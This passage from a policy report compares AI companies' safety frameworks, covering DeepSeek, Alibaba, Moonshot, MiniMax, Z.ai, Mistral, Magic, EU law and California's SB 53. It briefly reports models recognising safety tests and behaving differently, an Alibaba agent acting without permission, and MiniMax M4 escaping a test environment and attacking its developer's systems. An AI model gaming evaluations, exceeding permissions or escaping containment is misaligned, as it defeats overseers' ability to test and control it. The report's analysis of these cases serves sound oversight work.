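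### What EU law requires of DeepSeek

The Commission did not list DeepSeek as a signatory when the code opened in August 2025, and coverage of DeepSeek's policy does not mention it joining since. But the AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer that does not sign the code must find another way to show that it complies, and an obvious one is to follow the code's text without signing.

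The law has two levels of duties. All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, but the law exempts most free and open-source models from these last two duties.

The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. Its provider must then:

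- evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and other security threats

The law presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text, in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is

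6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the threshold. V4 Pro is far more capable and may be closer to the threshold or past it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. A developer that expected its next model to qualify would have reason to prepare a framework. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

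European law is therefore a plausible motive for the policy as well as a source of wording. But the policy does not look like an attempt to comply fully with the code. It omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which the code requires signatories to assess. The code also lets a developer reduce some of its work if a new model is at least as safe as a reference model whose own risks are acceptable. DeepSeek's tiers use reference models too, but do not require them to be safe.

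### Chinese safety researchers

DeepSeek could probably have learned of the European material from Concordia AI, which had attended a European AI Office workshop on standards for external evaluators. Concordia AI called its November study of V4 Pro 0813 a "systemic risk assessment". The study's five test areas match DeepSeek's four if chemical and biological risks are combined. Concordia AI had also co-written the Shanghai framework.

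The assessment and the policy also share a less obvious idea. Concordia AI compared the model's dangerous capabilities with those of the best closed and open-weight models, and its client, DeepSeek, uses the same two comparisons for the tiers in its policy. Either the two had discussed this approach, or one had taken it from the other.

DeepSeek published the policy roughly a week after the assessment, according to ChinaTechNews. A week was probably too short for DeepSeek to have written the policy out of alarm at the shutdown results. More likely, it planned the two together and used the assessment as an early trial of the approach it was about to announce.

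That would give Chinese researchers considerable influence over the content. They had a framework ready to use, knew the European terms and could run the tests. But there is no evidence that Concordia AI drafted the policy, and neither it nor Shanghai AI Laboratory could make DeepSeek adopt one. Their role explains how a company with little published work on severe risks could produce a fairly complete policy, but DeepSeek must have had some other reason to seek their help.

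### From wording to motive

How the EU text reached DeepSeek affects whether the policy counts as peer emulation. If DeepSeek's lawyers copied the code to prepare for the AI Act, then regulation caused the policy, though not through the kind of brokering that produced the Seoul commitments. If Concordia AI recommended the same passages as good practice, a professional network spread the idea. Competitors could have contributed in either case, because the EU code built on safety frameworks that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had already written. DeepSeek may therefore have adopted these companies' ideas even if it wasn't reacting to them.

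DeepSeek's next steps would be better evidence of why it published the policy than further comparison of the texts. If European law was the main reason, the company would probably add nuclear and radiological risks to the policy or sign the safety chapter of the code. If Chinese officials asked for the policy, other Chinese developers should soon publish similar documents with similar committees. If DeepSeek was following OpenAI and Anthropic, a revision might include conditions for pausing training.

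The file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, which makes the timing harder to interpret. If the company posted it earlier than intended, the date reveals little about its motives, and the three days between Anthropic's announcement and the policy may mean nothing. If an official or a lawyer objected, the reason for the objection could be better evidence of the pressures on DeepSeek than the policy itself.

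## Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and StepFun

None of these six companies appears to have published a safety framework by early December 2026. METR's December 2025 count included only Seoul signatories, and so none of the six. The Future of Life Institute found no framework from Alibaba in its July 2026 index. For the other five, the evidence since METR's count is mainly that nobody has reported a framework. DeepSeek is therefore the only Chinese company outside the commitments known to have written one.

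The six companies publish some other safety documentation, but little of it concerns severe risks.

| Company | Known safety documentation | In Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Guard models, some disclosure of misaligned behaviour, and an announcement about reducing cyberattack abilities | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Tests of Kimi K2 with harmful requests and jailbreaks | Yes |
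| Tencent | An announcement about reducing cyberattack abilities | Yes |
| ByteDance | No document on severe risks known | Yes |
| Baidu | No document on severe risks known | No |
| StepFun | No document on severe risks known | No |

### Alibaba

Developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes, so gaps in Alibaba's documentation affect many people outside the company. A business that builds a product on Qwen needs to know what Alibaba tested and what it left for others to test.

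The Future of Life Institute examined Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. It found no published tests in any of the five areas it checked: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. It also found no sign that outsiders had tested the model before release, and no programme that pays people to report jailbreaks and similar flaws. Alibaba did not reply to the institute's survey, where it could have described unpublished work.

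Alibaba has published nothing for Qwen 3.5 Max comparable to Meta's report on Muse Spark, which the same index covers. Meta found that without safeguards, Muse Spark reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model would substantially help an attacker. It then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. Readers may doubt that judgement, but they know what Meta found and how it responded.

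None of the nine companies in the index reported a human uplift trial for the model that the institute examined, and none reported an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Alibaba shares these gaps with Anthropic and OpenAI, but unlike them, it has not published any tests for dangerous capabilities.

The institute describes Alibaba's safety strategy as "two-layered", split between the Qwen team, which works on the models themselves, and Alibaba's security team. Reviewers raised the company's grade slightly because it has dedicated safety staff. The split could help, since a security team that does not build models may be more willing to object to one. But Alibaba has not published a governance structure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the security team can delay a Qwen release or only protect the service afterwards.

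**Disclosure of misaligned behaviour.** The institute credits Alibaba with disclosing "misalignment propensity" more openly than its peers. Broadly, this is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people who build or use it. This credit is hard to reconcile with the institute's own evidence tables, which list no test of scheming or misalignment for Qwen 3.5 Max.

The reviewers may have been thinking of behaviour that Alibaba had observed and reported, rather than systematic tests of each model. They gave the credit in the part of the index on current harms, where they also mention an Alibaba incident involving "agentic behaviors without permission" and say that the company "properly addressed it". Other developers can use a report of such an incident to check their own agents for the same behaviour, but they can't learn from it what Alibaba would do if its next model behaved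 worse.

**Guard models.** Alibaba also publishes Qwen3Guard, a family of small models released in September 2025 that label a user's request or another model's answer as safe, controversial or unsafe. The weights are public, so a company that runs Qwen on its own computers can run Qwen3Guard alongside it as a safeguard. DeepSeek leaves people who download its models to find such guardrails themselves.

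Qwen3Guard is a content-safety tool that can help a host block a request for a weapon recipe, but it cannot measure how much information about weapons the underlying model contains. An attacker who downloads Qwen can run it without Qwen3Guard.

观察者网 reported that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' cyberattack abilities. This step, Alibaba's most recent, is closer to what a safety framework would require, but a framework would also state which test result made the reduction necessary and whether the next model must meet the same standard.

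The institute recommends that Alibaba publish a full framework and governance structure. Of the six companies, Alibaba probably has the least work to do, since it already has safety teams, guard models and some experience reporting bad behaviour. It lacks a public rule that connects this work to release decisions.

### Moonshot AI

Moonshot's Kimi models are among the strongest with open weights, but the company has published much less about severe risks than the models' abilities warrant. Its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 does include a safety section, which compares the model's answers to hostile prompts with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Moonshot used an automated tool to generate the prompts, which covered harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. It tested both plain requests and several kinds of jailbreak.

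These tests, like DeepSeek's tests of R1, measure unsuitable answers rather than dangerous capabilities. Moonshot also did not say what result would have stopped the release.

In June 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an outside group, Neo Research, had found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) added that this ability had been close to zero in Chinese models a few months earlier and was now approaching the level of American models. In one case, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

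A model card can therefore mislead if it gives test scores without reporting how often the model appeared to recognise the test and whether it behaved differently when it did. Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2 came before the rise that Chow describes, so they may be less affected, but they cover a much older model.

Concordia AI used Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a comparison model when it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, so some of the public evidence on Kimi K3's risks comes from an assessment that a competitor paid for. Moonshot could presumably commission a similar assessment.

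Moonshot's lack of a framework is also evidence about whether companies adopt frameworks because their peers do, since Moonshot has made few known promises to any government. It has competed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google throughout the period in which they published and revised their frameworks, but their example has not led it to publish one so far. DeepSeek is a closer peer because it is also a Chinese company that publishes its model weights, but its policy is only days old.

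### Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and StepFun

Tencent's announcement on cyberattack abilities is the only known step by any of these four companies that is aimed at a severe risk. Like Alibaba, Tencent has not published a threshold that would require it to do the same for later models.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published more about the risks of ByteDance's models than ByteDance itself is known to have. ByteDance has no public standard for judging whether the laboratory's results, such as Doubao's frequent use of malicious code, are acceptable.

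According to Stanford HAI, Baidu used to keep its models closed but has begun to release the weights of some flagship models. This makes safety documentation more important. Baidu cannot correct those models once people have downloaded them, so tests before release matter much more.

Baidu and StepFun also receive less attention from outside testers. The Shanghai laboratory's February tests included neither company, and the Future of Life Institute's index does not grade them. A lack of bad findings about Ernie or StepFun's models is therefore very weak evidence that they are safe.

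### A count of 857 releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety results. It covered the six companies in this section, plus DeepSeek and two Seoul signatories, Z.ai and MiniMax. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, gives the main totals. The count runs from 2021 to 15 September 2026, so it excludes Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 and DeepSeek's policy.

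SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if a developer had published a specific result for a named model. The result could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of the same story. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) gives more details of the timing.

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share of 857 |
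|---|---|---|
| Result tied to the model, published by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result tied to the model, published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Result tied to the model, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| **All results tied to a model** | **31** | **3.6%** |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither category | 13 | 1.5% |

The last row is the total minus the other two groups. These 13 releases may have had some safety information that SemiAnalysis could not match to a specific model, but the press accounts contain no explanation for them.

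For the 16 late results, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Such delays matter most for open-weight models, because thousands of people may download one before they learn about a weakness.

Few of the results concerned severe risks. Antipov reports that only four of the nine documents available by launch described behavioural safety, and that only three documents covered cyberattack or biological capabilities. Z.ai's documentation for GLM-5.3 came closest to a real assessment of such capabilities.

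### What the percentages mean

The figure of 3.6 percent is easy to misread because SemiAnalysis weighted all releases equally, so a model that fits on a phone counts as much as one that competes with the best in the world. The nine companies made 857 releases, or about 95 each. That is far more than the number of flagship models any of them has produced, so most of the releases must be smaller, specialised or slightly updated versions.

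A developer's disclosure rate doesn't show which models it documented or how thoroughly. Suppose a developer releases a flagship and nine small versions of it. If it publishes thorough tests of the flagship and nothing else, its rate is 10 percent, although it has documented the model that matters most. If it publishes only a toxicity score for each small version, its rate is 90 percent.

Starting the sample in 2021 also lowers the figure, because models then were much weaker than today's and developers had little reason to test whether they could help with a biological weapon. But the age of the models cannot explain most of the result. Antipov reports that 93 percent of releases of reasoning models, a newer and more capable type, had no published safety results, compared with 94.9 percent of the whole sample.

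According to ПРАЙМ, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish reports of such tests. This finding is more telling, and it does not depend on how SemiAnalysis counted small versions. Concordia AI has since covered all three areas for V4 Pro 0813, but three months after the model's release.

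### Start-ups and large platforms

The press accounts give totals for all nine developers but no figures for each company, so the count doesn't show whether start-ups disclose more than large platforms. Percentages for each company would also be hard to compare. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, so its rate would look low beside that of a start-up with a few main models, even if both documented their flagships equally well.

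Other evidence does not point to company size as the deciding factor. Z.ai, a start-up, produced the document that came closest to a severe-risk assessment, and the Future of Life Institute calls the company more transparent than its Chinese peers. DeepSeek is also small compared with Alibaba, yet it published no safety results with V4 and received a lower grade from the institute. Large platforms have more staff for testing but also more to lose from publishing an embarrassing result.

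Z.ai and MiniMax both signed the Seoul commitments, but two companies are too few to show that signing has an effect, especially without figures for each. Signing might help explain Z.ai's greater openness, but the accounts of SemiAnalysis's count do not single out MiniMax for similar work.

### Private tests and official filings

China Economic Review points out that a company may have tested a model without publishing anything, so some of the 813 releases without a disclosure may have been tested. Digitimes had already reported that DeepSeek quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, and other companies may have done the same.

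Chinese developers also do compulsory tests that the public does not see. The Future of Life Institute lists security assessments before deployment, algorithm filings, records of training data sources and rules on what a model must refuse. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to carry out the security assessment. It is legally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding duties. Depending on the law, penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and authorities can suspend a service. The companies' filings are not public, so SemiAnalysis could not count them.

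The filings probably contain much about content safety and little about severe risks. In mid-2026, the institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addressed frontier risks or specified how companies should assess them. Antipov described a similar situation in October, after TC260 published its new framework, which sets no compulsory thresholds. The industry ministry's planned benchmark is unlikely to fill the gap, since Chen describes it as a response to concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

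Government policy may also discourage companies from delaying releases. Antipov reports that a government plan sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A company that held back a model for months to test for severe risks would be working against those targets, and it could not cite a legal duty as the reason for the delay.

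The Future of Life Institute warns against judging Chinese companies only by voluntary promises, which are more common in the United States. Chinese companies often prepare for draft laws and official standards before these take effect, so a lack of voluntary policies may partly reflect a different way of working with regulators. This caution is fair, but it makes government requests look more important. The six companies have built large compliance operations to meet state requirements, but have not published frameworks, which the state does not require.

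Local rules allow a small test of this pattern. Shenzhen, where Tencent has its headquarters, has required high-risk AI applications to be assessed in advance since 2022, but its regulation does not say which risks companies must assess. A draft standard in Shanghai, where StepFun is based, lists help with malicious software and biological or chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement as possible high-risk capabilities. However, its detailed testing requirement covers only cyberattacks, and the standard would be voluntary. If Shanghai adopted it and StepFun then published tests for cyberattack abilities alone, the standard would be a more likely explanation than StepFun following the example of OpenAI or DeepSeek.

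## Signatories that published no framework

Several companies signed the Seoul commitments but never published a safety framework. They are a useful comparison group for Alibaba, ByteDance and the other developers that never signed. If promising governments a framework leads companies to publish one, signatories should publish frameworks more often than similar companies that did not sign.

### The six companies on METR's list

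In December 2025 METR named six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM and Samsung had no framework for severe risks either. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, as did the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025).

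Ten months after the French summit of February 2025, none of the six had published a framework. Four had promised one by the summit. The other two, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed three days before it, so they could hardly have met that deadline. METR offers an example framework for companies whose models are below the frontier, which could have served as a template.

Whether a signatory published a framework depended heavily on its home country.

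| Home country | Signatories | With a framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 0 |

Most of these groups are tiny, but the large difference in results between the American and Chinese signatories is hard to dismiss, because both made the same promise to the same two governments.

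As of early December 2026, none of the six is known to have published a framework. For 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, the only evidence is that nobody has reported one. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so 01.AI and Inflection may have few duties left. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed, and 01.AI's founder said in early 2025 that the company would stop training the largest models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded body in Abu Dhabi, still publishes the weights of its Falcon models, but these are not among the world's strongest.

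Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, is harder to excuse for publishing no framework. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies in July 2026, and the institute's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. A company with that attitude might sign a summit commitment for diplomatic reasons and then give it little priority.

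Mistral also signed the EU code of practice, which does not require signatories to publish a full framework, so the company may have given European regulators a document that the public cannot see. The institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, so Mistral may have done more since then.

### Z.ai's disputed framework

The records on Z.ai appear to conflict. In a November 2025 evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's safety framework as published, with implementation in progress. In its July 2026 index, the institute wrote that Z.ai had no published framework.

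Z.ai did not withdraw a document between those dates. The earlier entry came from a survey that Z.ai had filled in itself, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced in the December 2025 edition of its index. One question asked companies to choose the best description of their framework from four options:

- no official framework published yet
- published, with implementation in progress
- published and substantially implemented
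- published and fully implemented

Z.ai chose the second option, and the evidence sheet repeats its wording. Z.ai named no document, while OpenAI, which chose the same option, added the name and date of its policy.

The form had no separate option for a company with an internal but unpublished framework, which may explain Z.ai's answer. Elsewhere in the survey, Z.ai reported a formal written policy of notifying regulators if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. Such a policy would be difficult to apply without an internal rule defining which risks are unacceptable. The institute also seems to have assumed that Z.ai had an internal framework. It advised Z.ai to "publicize the full safety framework", but told DeepSeek and Alibaba to "establish and publish" one.

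Alternatively, Z.ai may have meant the Chinese industry pledge, which the institute called a "commitment framework" in its July 2026 grading sheets. Neither an internal policy nor a pledge shared with other companies would be a published safety framework, so the July entry is correct.

Z.ai has nevertheless done more than most Chinese developers. It reported having 20 to 30 technical staff working on safety, and the institute credited it with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. According to SemiAnalysis, its documentation for GLM-5.3 came closest to a real assessment of dangerous capabilities. In November 2026 it also helped Concordia AI write guidance recommending thresholds at which developers should withhold open weights, but it has not publicly committed to any thresholds itself.

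### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute based its July 2026 index on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. The institute chose companies mainly by their position on a public ranking of models in April, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek was outside the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was continuing its research on very advanced AI.

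The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Experts then graded the companies in their own areas of expertise, using fixed standards rather than ranking the companies against one another. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

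The area on safety frameworks has four indicators, which the institute took from the non-profit SaferAI. They cover how a company identifies risks, how it sets and measures thresholds, how it reduces risks, and who is responsible. The table shows the grades for this area in the last two editions.

| Company | Seoul signatory | Framework by June 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
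| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | F |

All five companies with a framework scored higher than the four without one, but a framework alone earned little credit. xAI scored only one step above Z.ai because the reviewers found that nobody at xAI had clear authority to act on its thresholds. They also criticised higher-scoring companies for loosening their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, had replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors' actions.

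The four companies without a framework received credit for signing general commitments, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba received slightly more credit because they have dedicated safety teams.

The institute cannot verify what companies report about themselves for the index, as Z.ai's survey answer shows. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a D- reflects agreement or an average of very different grades.

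### Comparing signatories with non-signatories

Two pairs of companies in the index seem to offer a simple test of whether signing the Seoul commitments matters. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, both got a D- for safety frameworks, and their overall scores were 0.88 and 0.87. Mistral, which signed, got an F, as did DeepSeek, which did not sign, and Mistral's overall score was lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.47.

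These pairs show that a signature does not guarantee a framework. Two years after the Seoul summit, Z.ai and Mistral had not produced the framework central to the commitments, and nobody had penalised them. The institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three identically worded recommendations. In December 2025 Z.ai was rated one step above Alibaba, which then caught up without signing anything new or publishing a framework. Alibaba's rise may partly reflect changes to the review panel, since two of the eight earlier reviewers had left and a new one had joined.

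The pairs cannot show that signing has no effect, because they include only companies without frameworks. A fair comparison has to include the signatories that published one. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese companies outside the commitments had none. Signing may not explain this difference, since the companies most willing to write a framework may also have been the most willing to sign, and most of those that published are American.

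The grades are also too coarse for close comparisons. An F is the lowest grade, so two companies that get one may still handle risk very differently in private. Z.ai and Alibaba received similar grades partly because the reviewers judged them largely on the same document. The institute's grading sheets on safety frameworks listed only the Chinese industry pledge for both companies, although Z.ai had also signed the Seoul commitments.

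Comparing Chinese companies with one another removes some of these problems, because they work under the same national rules. At the end of 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, nor had any of the seven Chinese companies that this report treats as capable non-signatories. A year later, DeepSeek had published one and the signatories apparently still had not. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that signing made a Chinese company more likely to publish. DeepSeek's F is also out of date, since the institute graded it six months before its policy appeared.

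### MiniMax's restricted release of M4

MiniMax had no framework when it launched its M4 model on 3 December 2026, the same day DeepSeek posted its policy. It still took a significant safety measure by keeping some of the model's capabilities out of the public version. MiniMax says M4 is among the most capable Chinese and open-source models in most of the areas it tested, including coding and computer use.

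The company's own tests gave it good reason for caution. According to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, MiniMax reported that M4 could do the following:

- break modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks
- find and repair many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software
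- combine several flaws to escape a restricted test environment, gain greater control of an outside computer and attack MiniMax's own systems

The last finding led MiniMax to strengthen its internal security. The encryption result was partly known already. Ten days before the launch, TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) described research in which one of the company's internal models helped find attacks on experimental schemes.

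MiniMax will offer the restricted capabilities separately to a few approved research institutions in China. TrustList's software directory listing, *MiniMax M4*, identifies the capabilities as cybersecurity abilities and calls the separate version a "Cyber edition". TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported that MiniMax has also delayed publishing the weights until it and outside testers finish their safety evaluations, which it hopes will take only weeks.

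MiniMax tested for a severe risk, found one and changed its release plans, which is much closer to what a safety framework requires than anything else known from the company. But it has not announced which test result made the release restrictions necessary or what result would stop it from publishing the weights. It could release its next model, even one with the same abilities, without restrictions and without breaking any published rule.

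Deciding whether to publish the weights will be harder, because filters on MiniMax's servers would not cover downloaded copies and further training could undo restrictions built into the model. The outside evaluation will therefore be most useful if the testers try to undo those restrictions through further training before MiniMax publishes the weights.

MiniMax's decision also makes it harder to choose between peer emulation and government brokering as explanations. If a model attacks its developer's own systems, the developer has a strong reason to be careful, whatever competitors or officials do. But MiniMax could also have been following Anthropic, which earlier in 2026 restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, before publicly releasing a successor with more safeguards. Officials may have influenced the decision as well, since MiniMax is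 limiting the full version to "compliant" domestic institutions. Ma's article in the state-run Global Times quotes an expert who calls such restrictions "self-initiated", but a state newspaper's report is weak evidence that the government was not involved.

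## Developers outside China that never signed

Outside China, no developer that stayed out of the Seoul commitments appears to have published a safety framework. The most informative case is Magic, a small American start-up that builds coding models. It signed late, at least seven months after publishing a framework.

### Apple, LG, Ai2 and the newer start-ups

None of the twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 came from a non-signatory. Three established non-signatories outside China train general-purpose models, but none has publicly shown that it is close to the frontier.

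| Developer | Models and access to weights | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Mostly small models for its own devices; does not publish the weights of its main models | Principles for responsible AI, and tests for harmful content |
| LG AI Research | EXAONE models, with published weights | Reports on AI ethics |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | OLMo models, with published weights, training data and code | Research tools such as WildGuard, which detects harmful requests and answers |

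These documents cover content safety and general principles, so none is a safety framework. The lack of a framework matters less for Apple, which announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Apple is also a poor test of whether companies act without being asked, because it joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2024.

Several well-funded start-ups had no chance to sign at the Seoul summit. Former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month after the summit. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched in February 2025, days after the last signatories joined. Their founders knew OpenAI's framework first-hand, yet neither company was in METR's count. This is weak evidence against the idea that developers imitate each other's frameworks, since neither company had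 released a frontier model by the time of the count.

Reflection AI may become the most important of these companies. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models in the United States. If it succeeds, it will face the same decisions as DeepSeek about publishing weights.

### Magic's policy came before its signature

Magic's framework, the AGI Readiness Policy, was public by 6 July 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it that day in issue 378 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, as a series of "if then" commitments (Clark, 2024). Magic was not among the sixteen companies that had signed in Seoul six weeks earlier. It joined on 7 February 2025, according to MLex.

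The policy works in four steps:

1. Magic regularly tests its models on public and private coding benchmarks.
2. If a model scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic adds a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy. It does this before substantial further development or any public release.
3. If those tests are not ready in time, Magic halts development until they are.
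4. If a model crosses a red line in the tests, Magic adds safeguards. In the worst case, it pauses development until it has contained the danger.

LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming-contest problems. METR later listed a score of 48.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from April and May 2024, so Magic's trigger was roughly at the level of a leading model of the time. Below that level, Magic had publicly committed to little more than monitoring.

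Magic named four dangers and gave an example of how severe each would have to be.

| Danger | Level that would require strong safeguards |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | An expert attacker's costs fall at least tenfold, or someone with a talented student's skills, three months and $1 million of computing has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure |
| AI research | The model dramatically speeds up AI progress or can replace senior researchers |
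| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Given its own weights and a prompt to do so, the model can support itself through cybercrime and pay for any number of copies |
| Biological weapons | A non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert could make a new biological threat |

These levels are more concrete than DeepSeek's red lines, which have no numbers. Magic's levels would still be hard to test, because nobody can easily measure how much a model reduces the cost of an attack on a power grid. Magic called the levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests with experts later.

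METR found seven of the nine elements it lists as common to AI safety policies in Magic's policy. It did not find a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, which is a serious gap because the policy relies on a benchmark trigger.

METR also gives Magic no credit in its table for conditions on halting deployment. This seems too harsh, because METR noted in its August 2024 edition that Magic had promised not to deploy frontier coding models until it had tested them for dangerous capabilities and added safeguards.

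### Where Magic got the idea

Magic's main influences appear to have been other companies and METR. Clark called the policy "spiritually similar" to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, and reported that METR, which had worked with both companies, advised Magic. Magic's policy covers the same four dangers that METR identified in August 2024 when it compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For its security measures, Magic used recommendations from RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights.

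This makes Magic the clearest early case of a company that published a framework without any known government request. Governments may still have influenced it indirectly. The Seoul summit had just drawn attention to such frameworks, and a statement that ministers signed there also discussed autonomous replication. California's legislature was considering an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols. As a Californian start-up that hoped to train such models, Magic had reason to prepare, although the governor vetoed the bill that September.

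Magic was advised by METR, which knew the leading frameworks well and wanted more companies to write their own, so Magic's policy was not purely an imitation of its competitors' policies. Concordia AI may have played a similar role for DeepSeek.

Adopting the policy was also easy for Magic, which had no frontier model in 2024 and so could promise expensive tests without having to run them soon. The policy shows that a small company will copy the form of its larger competitors' frameworks, but it is much weaker evidence that the company will accept delays or lost sales once its models become dangerous.

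### Whether Magic has applied the policy

Magic has not publicly reported applying the policy, but its models are now strong enough that it matters whether the company does. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reported that the company's newest base model predicted unseen text and code better than every publicly available open-weight base model. A base model has completed the first stage of training, before developers teach it to follow instructions or solve problems.

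After brief further training in mathematics, the model solved 72 percent of a private set of competition problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest closed models, solved all of them.

Magic did not publish a LiveCodeBench score. A model with these results would very probably exceed 50 percent once Magic had trained it for coding, since leading models were already close to that score in mid-2024. If one of Magic's models has met the trigger, the company should have added its tests and safeguards to the policy before substantial further development. It may have done so internally, but there are no published results that outsiders could use to check.

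Magic had not released the new model by September, so its promises about public deployment had not yet taken effect. It said in a footnote that it planned to publish an updated policy covering conditions for deployment, safety requirements during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and alignment research. The update would be a natural place to report whether and when a model had reached the 2024 trigger.

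Magic's 2024 policy lists a model that can replace senior machine-learning researchers as a danger, but the company's stated goal is to build the best model for coding and autonomous AI research. If it succeeds, it will cross its own threshold and need safeguards for its internal use of the model as well as for customers. In the policy, Magic mentions automated internal monitoring only as something it may do.

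### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

Frameworks have become harder to interpret since 1 January 2026, when California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. The law requires a "large frontier developer" to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. A developer has to meet two conditions to be covered:

- It has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later training such as reinforcement learning.
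- Together with its affiliates, it had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition was a late addition to the Californian bill. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quoted a draft that defined large developers by computing power alone, and described the bill as a lighter version of the European code.

According to the passages that METR quotes, a developer's framework has to explain how it:

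- defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- reduces the risks it finds
- reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased weights

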